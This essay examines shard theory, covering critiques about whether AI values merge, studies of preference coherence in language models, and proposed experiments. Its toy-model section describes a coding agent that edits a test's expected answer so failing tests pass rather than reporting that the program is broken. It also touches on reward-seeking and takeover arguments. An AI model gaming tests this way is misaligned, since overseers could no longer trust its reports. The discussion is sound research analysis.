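The idea that a mind has parts that want different things is much older than shard theory. Kaj Sotala, in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, models the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no simple hierarchy. He asks how such a collection could behave coherently, meaning roughly that a person who learns of a better way to reach her goals will switch to it. This is hard to explain because many ways of combining preferences produce no consistent ranking.

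Majority voting is a well-known way for subagents to produce circular preferences. Suppose one of a person's subagents ranks juice above play and play above sleep, another ranks play above sleep and sleep above juice, and a third ranks sleep above juice and juice above play. Two of the three then prefer juice to play, two prefer play to sleep, and two prefer sleep to juice, so whatever she is doing, most of her subagents would rather do something else. Adding up the subagents' bids avoids this cycle as long as the context stays the same, but if the shards' strengths change between contexts, her preferences can still be circular over the course of a day.

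Pope and Turner deny that shards are full subagents. In many subagent models, each part ranks outcomes and acts fairly rationally on its ranking. A shard may be only a few if-then rules. Even a more complex shard need not do its own planning, because it can influence a planner it shares with other shards. Subagent models can also include parts that evolution built in, whereas every shard is learned.

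Sotala has pointed out that his model is closer to shard theory than this contrast suggests. His subagents can also be inactive most of the time. They send competing bids to a selection mechanism, whose choice depends partly on how well each subagent has predicted past events. Some subagents are "habitual", meaning that they mostly carry out strategies that reward has strengthened. He later came to prefer words like "subsystems" and "parts", since "agent" implies more goal-direction than a habit has. Shard theory remains distinctive mainly for its account of where the parts come from, and for the resulting prediction that the situations in which reward strengthened a value indicate when it will be active.

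*Shard Theory* allows large shards to become intelligent enough to negotiate with each other and work around the simpler ones, which makes them very similar to subagents. Some advocates even expect that the shards capable of planning will eventually take control.

### What the account leaves open

Pope and Turner have not specified how a planner combines bids, what sets the weight of each shard, or how the planner itself works. It is also unsettled whether shards share a world model. According to *Shard Theory*, they share one to the extent that they use the same detectors for things like juice and adults. A shard with its own detectors would have its own world model, which would guide behaviour only while that shard was active. An agent with such shards could know in one context that a route had closed and act in another as if it were still open, and an experimenter could easily mistake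 this behaviour for a reflex.

It is also unclear whether imagined situations can activate a shard. When a planner considers possible futures, the thought of one with juice in it might activate the juice-shard just as the sight of juice does. The shard could then influence any decision in which the baby thought of getting juice, even in places where she had never drunk any. The more easily such thoughts arise, the less the value depends on the surroundings, and the more the agent will behave as if it had a unified goal. If only the scene in front of her can activate the shard, the baby may fail to pursue juice in an unfamiliar room even though she knows how to get it.

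The theory's account of learning is also incomplete. *Shard Theory* admits it has no tidy explanation of why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward or punishment. The brain's reward circuits are too simple to identify what went wrong. Shards may come to influence what a person thinks about, and so what she learns from, but the overview regards this as underexplained.

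Turner has restated the theory for neural networks in a way that avoids several of these questions. A network computes abstract features of its input, such as whether a sentence is about cars. Different influences on its decisions come to depend on different features, and together these influences produce its behaviour. For example, it might write more positively when the feature for cars is active. This version is easier to look for in a real network because it needs no planner or bids. But it is also weaker, since a network that wrote cheerfully about cars by reflex would satisfy it. Turner still describes people and AIs as having many goals that situations activate, which is the claim that goes beyond reflexes.

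Looking back in October 2024, he judged the theory broadly correct but wished he had called it a "frame", and said he hoped to supervise work on a formal version. He also finds it harder to apply to chatbots than to agents that act in an environment. In a maze, a shard might be about the cheese or a corner of the maze, but it is much less obvious what a chatbot's shards would be about.

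## The case for a single goal, now or after more training

Some critics accept much of Pope and Turner's story about how values begin, but doubt that the values stay separate. They make two claims. The first is that present networks like the CoinRun agent already pursue a single goal, and their behaviour varies only because their situation does. The second is that separate values will merge as systems become more capable, or that one will come to dominate. An experiment that found two context-dependent values in a small network would be evidence against the first claim, but would hardly affect the second.

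### Selection for reward

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who broke shard theory down into nine claims in December 2022, argues that varied training can leave reward as the only thing common to success at every task. He expects such training to weaken stand-ins for reward, like reaching the far wall, and to favour strategies that pursue reward itself. He cites research in which retraining on better-balanced examples was generally enough to remove many misleading correlations. The few CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins had a similar effect, but that agent may have learned to value the coin rather than the 10 points.

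Chan thinks reward describes an agent's aim only approximately. He borrows the researcher Rohin Shah's comparison to Newtonian mechanics, which is a good first approximation in most cases but wrong in some important ones.

Turner replies that selection acts only on behaviour that occurs in training. Suppose AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could earn a million points from a glitch by performing 300 precise actions in a row. An agent that maximised reward would use the glitch. But if the program chose at random among ten actions at each step, it would find the sequence about once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts, so training would almost certainly never reinforce it. Turner adds that networks often fall short of the maximum reward even in the episodes they train on.

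Selection has even less influence on what an agent will do after training. Turner compares it to interviewing a dogsitter. You can turn away someone who steals from you during the interview, which protects you a little, because people who steal while you watch will probably also steal when you don't. But you can't use the interview to tell an honest sitter from a thief who waits until you have left.

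Defenders of the selection argument answer that trained agents often do well in new situations. An agent trained on an Atari game usually still scores well from a different starting position, so whatever it pursues must be closely related to the score, at least in situations similar to training. In the same discussion, Turner estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up making decisions mainly based on a close stand-in for reward, and about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. He made these estimates before he became more worried about reward optimizers.

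An agent's values wouldn't necessarily merge even if Chan is right about stand-ins. An agent trained on both mazes and sonnets could have one value that is active only in mazes and another that is active only when it writes, and still earn as much reward as an agent with a single goal that covers both. Varied training removes aims that fail at some of the tasks where they are active, but it doesn't favor combining two aims that each work in their own setting. Tasks that require the agent to trade one aim off against the other would put more pressure on it to combine them.

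### Shards that avoid their rivals

Shard theory itself, as Chan describes it, includes another route to a single goal. A shard that plans can keep the agent out of situations that activate its rivals. For example, someone who values her health might walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop. Her sweets-shard then stays inactive and gains no strength from sugar, while her health-shard continues to gain strength elsewhere. In a network, techniques that shrink unneeded weights might eventually remove the inactive shard.

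Chan illustrates this with a model in which each shard produces one number, and softmax turns the numbers into the probability that the agent follows each shard. If the health-shard and the sweets-shard both start at 2, she follows each half the time. If the health-shard rises to 3 while the sweets-shard stays at 2, she follows the sweets-shard 27% of the time. This falls to 12% when the health-shard reaches 4 and 0.7% when it reaches 7.

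The model leaves out context, which is what the dispute is about, by assuming that strength gained in the street carries over to the shop. Chan describes the shards that take control as pursuing their goals strategically in all contexts, so the argument starts with a value that is already active everywhere. If the health-shard is at 7 in the street but still at 2 in the shop, she is as likely as ever to buy sweets once she goes in. Similarly, a dieter who succeeds by keeping biscuits out of the house may still eat plenty at a friend's.

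A network would also have to do this steering during training, because its shards can't lose strength once its weights are fixed. Designers often decide where each training episode begins, and if they start some episodes inside the sweet shop, the sweets-shard will keep earning reward. After training, a planning shard could still control most of the agent's behavior by keeping it away from other shards' triggers. Those shards would remain, though, and could take over whenever somebody put the agent in front of one of their triggers.

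Chan is unsure whether one shard would come to dominate the others or the shards would merge. A merger would also produce a unified goal if the merged values kept the same relative weight in every context.

### From many values to one principle

Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI risk, proposes a different process in *Value systematization*. An agent may come to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. For example, someone who hates lying, keeps promises and looks after friends might conclude that these things matter because they affect people's welfare. If she then adopts welfare as her only principle, she will lie whenever lying increases it. Ngo thinks this is the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire misaligned goals broad enough to give it a reason to take over.

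One reason to systematize values is that they can conflict. Rules against lying and against betraying a friend don't settle what to do when only a lie would protect the friend. But people often act on whichever value feels stronger at the time, as shards with context-dependent strengths would. Another possible reason is that explicit reasoning requires people to put their values into words, and they can only reason with fairly simple statements.

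It is unclear how far even people unify their values. One sceptic suspects that many self-described strict utilitarians have not really done so, and that the part of them that argues for utilitarianism conflicts with other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Broad concern can also be just a means to a narrow end. An agent that loves only Alice and Bob but can plan on a large scale might work to improve the whole economy for their sake.

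If an agent unifies its values, the result may be hard to predict. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of people who probably could not bring themselves to murder 100,000 others one by one, but can drop a nuclear bomb. A person who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant victims, or to care less about those in front of her. People also don't necessarily settle a conflict in favor of their strongest feeling. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking her opponents and feel only faint unease about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over.

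### Can narrow drives add up to intelligence?

Soares was responding to Turner's sketch of how to train an AI that reliably cares about diamonds. He doubts that the plan would produce a generally intelligent system. If training is only about diamonds, it produces a robot that steers toward diamonds without particularly learning to think. If the designers add environments in which it has to think, the rewards there will also strengthen other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The diamond value itself may be a mixture of attractions to glittering things, stones cut in a certain style and being near diamonds.

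This is a serious objection to the diamond plan, but on its own it implies that the system will end up with more values. A single goal would emerge only if the system later reflected on its values and resolved the conflicts between them. Under shard theory, capable systems also gain intelligence by learning to predict, as well as from reward. Soares's argument is therefore stronger for skills that prediction may not teach, such as deciding what to investigate next.

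An agent can also choose actions by their predicted consequences without having one fixed objective, if it judges those consequences by whichever values are active. In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of research on AI errors, one commenter argues that AI companies want systems that stay on course through long chains of reasoning, because new problems require this. Another replies that people get better at pursuing their projects and take up new ones without having one grand project that all the others serve. Training on long tasks does give an agent a reason to keep its aim steady until the task is finished, but the next task could still activate a different aim.

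### The missing middle

Ngo also complains that shard theory's advocates are so eager to refute the picture of a rational maximizer that they neglect the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. He would prefer a theory in which simple rules combine into larger units that become more goal-directed at each level, an idea he traces to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*.

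Another critic says that the theory starts with rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other, but doesn't explain how the rules become such shards. It was already unclear how a bag of heuristics could turn into a rational agent, and on this criticism, the same problem now arises for each shard inside the agent.

Turner agreed there was a substantial gap, and said he was working on pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan and reflect. But he denied ignoring the question, and pointed to his diamond proposal, which discusses how an agent's values might converge. He had stopped developing the theory in public partly because he had not yet confirmed that real networks form several situational shards, and he turned to experiments instead.

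The juice story describes how reward could produce a planner that looks one step ahead, which covers a little of the range between reflex and a unified goal. It doesn't explain whether a shard still depends on context as its planning improves. Without that explanation, shard theory has no firm prediction to counter the forecast that values will merge.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

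Researchers have tested whether the choices of language models become more consistent as the models become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented 23 models with pairs of outcomes, in both orders, and required each model to pick one. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

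P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the gap is 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. When one set of utilities predicts a model's choices well, those choices fit a single ranking.

The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models had preference cycles (choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

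These results are evidence that present models have something like a unified ranking of outcomes, at least when they are simply asked which outcome they prefer. But a model with context-dependent values could be just as consistent, because the questions have nearly the same format and might always activate the same values. Mazeika and colleagues checked that the results survived translation, rewording and unrelated text before the question, but none of these checks gave the model a different task.

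Later work supports the trend with scale, but not uniformly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that preference cycles were rarer in more capable models across the 20 it tested (correlation −0.67). Part of this may be because more capable models are less prone to picking an option for its position, first or second, which the measure deliberately counts as incoherence. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* also found coherent preferences in a range of recent models.

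Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. In one set, a person's ten minutes of happiness range from a flicker of contentment to the most intense joy of her life. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death, 20 times per pair. As the happiness increases, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it over saving the alligator.

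The models ranked the versions against each other with an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 59.5% of their comparisons with a fixed alternative held up across all seven versions. Larger models did not consistently do better, as the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
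| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one changed answer out of 20 can be enough to fail a whole series. It can also be too lenient, because a model that always prefers the alligator passes, however happy the person is. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% with reasoning on, but its average choices barely changed as the outcomes improved. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which model has the most unified values. Still, the reversals do show that choices can fit well overall and contain many local contradictions.

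### Errors that differ between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence through mistakes. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ between attempts. If a robot is meant to stop at a line but always stops 3 metres past it, its squared error is 9, all from bias. If it stops 3 metres past the line half the time and 3 metres short the other half, its squared error is still 9, but all from variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal should have errors that come mostly from bias.

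Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. It was also higher in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, so difficulty can't fully explain the rise.

Scale had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target sooner than how to follow a steady path to it.

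In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model that almost never errs can score near 1 if its few mistakes are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. He adds that in another family, Gemma 3, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments on reasoning length don't settle the conclusion either, because a model that is struggling may both reason for longer and guess more, without the length causing the inconsistency.

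Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers on the study, accepts that it measures only the make-up of a model's errors, not their number or the consistency of its successes. He still thinks random errors are preferable, because any unintended goal would then vary from run to run. He makes an exception for models whose training directly rewarded the wrong goal. On scale, he claims only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. That is a reasonable reading of the results, and it doesn't contradict the finding that larger models have fewer preference cycles.

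Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers to find a stable ranking, while Hägele and colleagues study how much individual attempts vary. Both patterns could appear in the same model, since it may always have the same goal but get different results because it pursues that goal unreliably. Neither study was designed to detect values that switch on and off with context. An agent that always goes for coins near walls and always ignores them elsewhere would make very consistent errors, and a model's preferences may form a consistent ranking in one setting that doesn't hold in another.

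### The same choice in a different task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, did vary the setting. They had five models choose between pairs of 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad order barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings in different settings. But on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another also varied by setting. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

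Some of the changes involved serious questions. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings. Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to context by the share of significant changes, and the smallest, Llama 8B, was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in these results suggests that context matters less as models improve.

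A separate experiment on how the models rank countries suggests that the differences are more than random variation. For one model, changing the writing task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10% and changing the randomness of its answers did so in 5%.

This fits shard theory better than it fits one fixed ranking of outcomes. But a model with a single aim, such as writing what its reader expects, would also make different choices in a Reddit post and a school essay. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the setting changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants.

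## Observations that would tell the three views apart

Most comparisons between contexts are as ambiguous as the one between writing tasks, because a new setting can change an agent's cues, knowledge, abilities and aims at the same time. To tell the three views apart, an experimenter has to change one of these and hold the others fixed.

Turner gives an example in which reinforcement learning trains an agent on mazes where it starts on the left and the exit, which is always red, is somewhere in the right half. He thinks the agent may learn both to go right and to go to red things. In a new maze, it would then head right if nothing red were in view and head for a red square if one were, finding its way competently in both cases.

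The prediction would be wrong if the agent ignored red squares, or wandered when it couldn't see one. But if the prediction holds, both rival views can explain the result too. Reflexes could link red pixels at the top left of the image to moving up or left, and an image without red to moving right. An agent whose only goal was the exit would also go to red squares, because exits have always been red, and would otherwise go right, because that is where exits have been. Its beliefs about where the exit is would differ between mazes while its goal stayed the same.

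If a wall in the maze blocks the direct path to the red square, and the only way round begins by leading away from it, an agent with simple reflexes will get stuck at the wall. An agent that goes round is steering toward something. To find out whether it has a fixed ranking of outcomes, the experimenter can put a red square on the left of every maze, leave the way to the right equally open, and change only the pattern on the floor. If the agent then reliably goes to the red square on familiar floors and to the right on unfamiliar ones, no fixed ranking of red squares and right-hand sides can explain its behavior, unless the floor pattern counts as part of the outcome. An agent that only wants the exit could still behave this way if it believed that red squares were exits on some floors and not on others, so the experimenter also has to check its beliefs.

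### Deriving the predictions

We can use the same reasoning to make predictions for other tests. A small child who usually gets her juice from the kitchen fridge may have a reflex for opening the fridge, a juice-shard that is active mainly in the kitchen, or a constant desire for juice.

One day she watches her father put the juice in a cupboard. This is a *route change*, where the old action no longer brings the outcome but a different one does. If she has only a reflex, she will still open the fridge. If she is steering toward juice, she will open the cupboard, whether her desire is constant or depends on being in the kitchen. A route change therefore separates a reflex from steering toward an outcome, but doesn't show whether she would want juice in other contexts. The test works best in a setting close to training, where a shard should be active. If she ignored the cupboard in a stranger's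 house, she might have only a reflex, or she might have a juice-shard that the house didn't activate.

The child also has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that an agent can take into account when it settles on a policy from changes that happen afterwards without its knowledge. An experimenter can use both kinds. If the child's father moves the juice secretly, even a child who steers toward juice should go to the fridge. If she goes straight to the cupboard, she is using other information, such as the smell, or searching at random. Either would cast doubt on what her success meant when the juice was moved openly.

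Suppose someone offers a child the juice she drinks at home, but in a plain glass in a waiting room, with none of the cues from home. A reflex tied to those cues would not fire. If she has a constant desire for juice, she will want it as much as she would in the kitchen, provided she is equally thirsty. If she has a juice-shard tied to the kitchen, she will want it less, even though she recognises it and could easily reach it. But if the sight or thought of juice is enough to activate the shard, her desire should not drop. Advocates of shard theory therefore have to decide beforehand which features activate the shard. A training record can help, since it shows which features were present when the reward came.

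The experimenter can also test the subject in a series of rooms that look less and less like her kitchen. All three views allow her to get juice less often as the rooms become stranger, so the experimenter should measure both how often she chooses juice over something else and how efficiently she gets it once she has started. If she has reflexes, both should decline, because the familiar cues become weaker and appear in the wrong places. If she has a shard, she should choose juice less often but still get it efficiently when she does. If her desire is constant, she should keep choosing juice until she no longer knows where to find it or how to get it. When testing a network, the experimenter should also check which rooms the network treats as similar, since it may treat two images as very different when people can hardly tell them apart.

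Removing a cue midway through the task is less informative. Suppose a picture of juice on the fridge door starts a child walking, and someone takes it down when she is halfway there. A chain of reflexes stops if its next link needed the picture, while a stored sequence continues without it. A child with a constant desire continues as long as she thinks the juice is still there. A child with a juice-shard could stop or continue, because her memory of the picture may keep the shard active. It would be more informative if she stopped pursuing the juice and competently pursued something else, while still knowing that she could have it, and went back to it when the picture returned.

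The most direct test of gating is to compare trade-offs across settings. If the child will give up two biscuits for a juice in the kitchen, a constant ranking implies that she will also give up two in the garden. With shards, she may give up two in the kitchen but only one in the garden. The comparison is fair only if she is equally hungry and thirsty in both places, and equally sure of getting what she picks. The experimenter should also vary the number of biscuits within each setting. A child who reaches for whatever is most eye-catching may also choose differently in the garden, but her choices won't follow the amounts on offer unless larger piles are also more eye-catching. Trhlik and colleagues measured rates of this kind in language models.

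### The shopper who skips the sweets aisle

An experimenter can also look for agents that avoid their own triggers. Imagine a shopper who needs bread and milk. The shortest way from one to the other is down the sweets aisle, but she walks around it because she knows she will want sweets once she sees them. If her desire for sweets were the same everywhere, seeing them would not change what she wanted, and the detour would waste time. A pure collection of reflexes could not plan the detour, because planning it requires predicting how she will react.

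A shopper's detour around the sweets aisle is weaker evidence for shards than it seems, because a shopper whose only goal is her health might also take it if she had a reflex for grabbing sweets. The detour shows that she expects something in the aisle to influence her. To find out whether that influence steers her toward sweets, the experimenter would have to put her in the aisle and change the route to the sweets, for example by locking them in a cabinet and leaving the key at the till. A grabbing reflex would not make her fetch the key.

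The detour may also be a reflex. Perhaps she once turned left after the bread by chance, felt better for having bought no sweets, and now turns left automatically. A better test would use an unfamiliar shop with a floor plan at the entrance. If she plans a way around the sweets there, she is predicting where they are and how they would affect her.

It also matters that the shopper avoids the sweets aisle because she expects it to activate a desire she already has. People who have never taken cocaine may avoid it because they expect it to create a new craving. An agent with a unified goal would have reason to do the same, since a new craving would interfere with its goal.

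The absence of such avoidance is weak evidence against shard theory, because an agent could have many context-dependent values without being able to avoid their triggers. To avoid a trigger, the agent needs a value that is active beforehand and can guide its planning, as well as some knowledge of its other values. Turner's maze agent, for example, would have to take a longer path to the right to keep a red square out of view, which requires a model of itself as well as of the maze.

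The table compares the three views on all six tests, for an agent that has the necessary skills and information.

| Test | Reflexes | Context-triggered values | Unified goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route change | Repeats the old action or gets stuck | Takes the new route where the value is active | Takes the new route in every context |
| Same outcome without the training cues | Does not respond | Pursues it less | Pursues it as much as before |
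| Settings less and less like training | Responds less often and less skilfully | Chooses the aim less often, but pursues it skilfully | Keeps choosing the aim until knowledge or skill fails |
| Cue removed midway | Stops, or blindly completes a stored sequence | Switches to another aim, or continues if memory keeps the value active | Continues while the outcome seems within reach |
| Trade-offs between aims | Follow the stronger cue and largely ignore amounts | Follow amounts, at a rate that differs between contexts | Follow amounts, at the same rate in every context |
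| Avoiding its own triggers | Only as a trained response | Possible if a planning value is active beforehand | No reason to, unless it also has unwanted reflexes |

### Why devaluation alone misleads

Outcome devaluation is missing from the table because it can make a shard look like a habit. Since a juice-shard aims at juice and not at reward, the child may still go for juice after it stops producing reward, at least until further learning weakens the shard. An experimenter who counted this as a failure to respond to devaluation would conclude that the child was acting out of habit, even though she might be steering toward juice flexibly.

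The problem is worse with machines. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two ways of devaluing an outcome for a language model agent. The experimenter can set its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or can tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Feeding a mouse takes away its appetite, but neither of these methods does that to an agent, which could learn that the outcome no longer earns anything and still want it.

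Moving the juice to a different lever after it stops being rewarded can distinguish the three views. If an agent has learned to press the left lever for juice and the juice moves to the right lever, habit will keep the agent pressing the left one. An agent that wants juice will press the right lever once it knows about the move. An agent that wanted juice only for the reward will press neither.

Researchers have run into a similar problem with people. After de Wit and colleagues failed to reproduce Tricomi's habit experiment with snacks, two other groups tried. They also found that longer training made no difference, but most of their participants kept responding for the food they had just eaten their fill of. Both groups concluded that the task created habits so readily that one day of training was enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*,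 suspected instead that many participants still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it straight away, so they could save it for later, and some may have thought that collecting more counted as doing well.

To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Of 107 students, about half trained for one day and the rest for three. The length of training again had no effect, but this time most people stopped responding for the devalued outcome. Habit-like responding was more common among people on whom the devaluation had worked less well, including those who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers reanalyzed data from the two earlier groups and found the same relationship. These analyses are correlational, and not all were planned in advance, but they show how easily an experimenter can mistake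 a persistent desire for a habit.

Some behaviour depends on an outcome and still persists after that outcome is devalued. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments on this, including one in which rats first learned that one signal came before sugar and another before food pellets. Then, without the signals, they learned to pull a chain for one food and press a lever for the other. When the signals returned, each made the rats favour the action that earned the matching food. The signals and actions had never occurred together during training, so reward could not have linked them directly. Each signal seems to work by bringing a particular food to mind.

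The experimenters then made the rats averse to one of the foods by pairing it with a toxin. The rats worked less for that food overall, but its signal still made them work harder for it. This looks a little like a shard, since a cue favours whichever action earns a particular outcome. But the rats had already learned each action through reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal would have led them to find a new route to the food.

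The effect is less persistent in people. In one experiment, a signal for a particular lemonade made participants work harder for it. After the experimenters gave the lemonade a nasty taste, the effect disappeared when participants had to drink their earnings after each block of the test. When they could take the bottles away with them, it disappeared in the first block but came back in the second. Eder and Dignath argue that strong devaluation suppresses such tendencies but weak devaluation does not.

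The method of devaluation may matter as well as its strength. Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, found that letting rats fill up on one food disrupted the effect of its signal, although making rats averse to a food had not done so in earlier work. This is possibly because rats become used to the taste and smell of a food they have just eaten a lot of, and the signal's effect may depend on those features. Devaluing an outcome can therefore change how vividly it comes to mind as well as how much the animal wants it.

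### A toy model

A made-up example can show why both a change of context and a change of route are necessary. Suppose a coding agent aims both to get tests to pass and to report accurately. These aims conflict when a test fails because the program is wrong and the agent can't fix it. The agent can either change the test's expected answer so that the test passes or report that the program doesn't work.

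Let w₁ be the weight of passing tests and w₂ the weight of accurate reporting. In this illustration, the chance of choosing to pass the test is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−3(w₁ − w₂)))

If the weights are equal, the chance is 50%. The number 3 determines how quickly it moves away from 50% as the weights diverge.

Suppose an agent always gives accurate reporting a weight of 0.5, but gives passing tests a weight of 0.9 when working in code and 0.2 when writing email. In code, the difference is 0.4, so the agent chooses to pass the test 77% of the time. In email, where it could ask a colleague to change the expected answer, the difference is −0.3, so it asks 29% of the time. An agent that gave passing tests a fixed weight of 0.7 would choose to pass the test 65% of the time in both settings.

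Testing these agents only in code would hardly separate them. In 20 attempts, the first would choose to pass the test about 15 times and the second about 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in 20 attempts by email, the first would do so about 6 times and the second about 13.

Reflexes could produce the same choices as the context-dependent weights. Suppose a third agent has a reflex, cued by a failing test, to change the particular file where the expected answer has always been. An error message that fills the screen triggers the reflex 77% of the time. In email, where somebody only mentions the failure, the cue is weaker and the agent asks for the change 29% of the time. Comparing code with email will not distinguish this agent from the first, because their choices are identical.

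Suppose the expected answer then moves from the old file to a database, and the agent can read a note explaining the move. The agent with context-dependent weights still chooses to pass the test 77% of the time in code, now by changing the database. The agent with a reflex changes the old file 77% of the time, and the test keeps failing. The agent with a fixed weight also switches to the database, so moving the answer would not by itself distinguish it from the context-dependent agent.

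| Agent | Chooses to pass the test, in code | In email | After the route change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent weight | 77% | 29% | Changes the database |
| Fixed weight | 65% | 65% | Changes the database |
| Reflex | 77% | 29% | Changes the old file |

### Does the agent know it could succeed?

The model assumes that the agent expects both options to work. Without this assumption, a fixed weight can produce the pattern that seemed to require a changing one. Suppose an agent always gives passing tests a weight of 0.9, but multiplies it by its estimate of the chance of success. In code, it is certain that its change will work, so the result is 0.9. In email, it thinks there is only a 22% chance that the colleague will agree, so the result is about 0.2. It then chooses to pass the test 77% of the time in code and 29% in email, although its values are the same in both.

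To control for this, the experimenter can let the agent see that the colleague always agrees. As it becomes nearly certain of agreement, the agent with a fixed weight should also choose to pass the test by email 77% of the time. The agent whose weight depends on context should stay near 29%.

Mistaken beliefs have also confused research on people. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* reviews 11 devaluation tests of the theory that drug users act out of habit. Eight count against it. The review attributes the other three to participants who had not engaged with the task, and so did not know which action earned which outcome. Someone who doesn't know that the left key earns crisps has no reason to avoid it when she no longer wants crisps. Schulz and Scheuber describe the same difficulty in a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients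 responded for worthless outcomes more often than other people did, but also knew less about what each response earned. In their proposed test for machines, the experimenter therefore asks the agent which outcome each response earns.

An agent's answers may not match the information it acts on, so some researchers look for beliefs inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a classifier that estimates, from a language model's internal activity, what the model represents in each square of a grid. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the map the classifier decoded. The figure ranged from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in grids with few walls. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves by an agent with an inaccurate picture of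 the grid.

Some of those matches could be coincidence, since in an open grid two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal. It is also unclear whether the model acts on what the classifier finds. When the researchers altered the activity in a single layer at the points in the text from which they had decoded the maps, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, and only at certain other points.

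### Is the agent able to succeed?

An agent may also want an outcome in a new setting and know that it is available, but lack the skill to get it. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. The experimenter can check the coding agent's ability by explicitly telling it, in the email setting, to get the expected answer changed. If it can't write a request that a colleague would understand, its failure to do so unprompted isn't evidence of how much it values passing tests. If an agent has learned only from reward, the experimenter can offer a reward for the action, preferably to a copy of the agent, since the reward may change its weights.

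Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a measure. They ask how much of its ability a model uses toward a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy. The researchers first had the model estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If towers averaged 15 cm with random choices, 17 cm with the simulated builder and 16 cm with the model, the model would score 0.5. A model that estimates heights poorly can still score 1 if its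 towers are as tall as the simulated builder's.

Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1. They were often reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower, partly because they took too few measurements. Telling them to try harder helped only somewhat. A low score might mean that a model cares less about accuracy in the larger task, or that combining several skills is itself a skill, which the separate tests don't measure.

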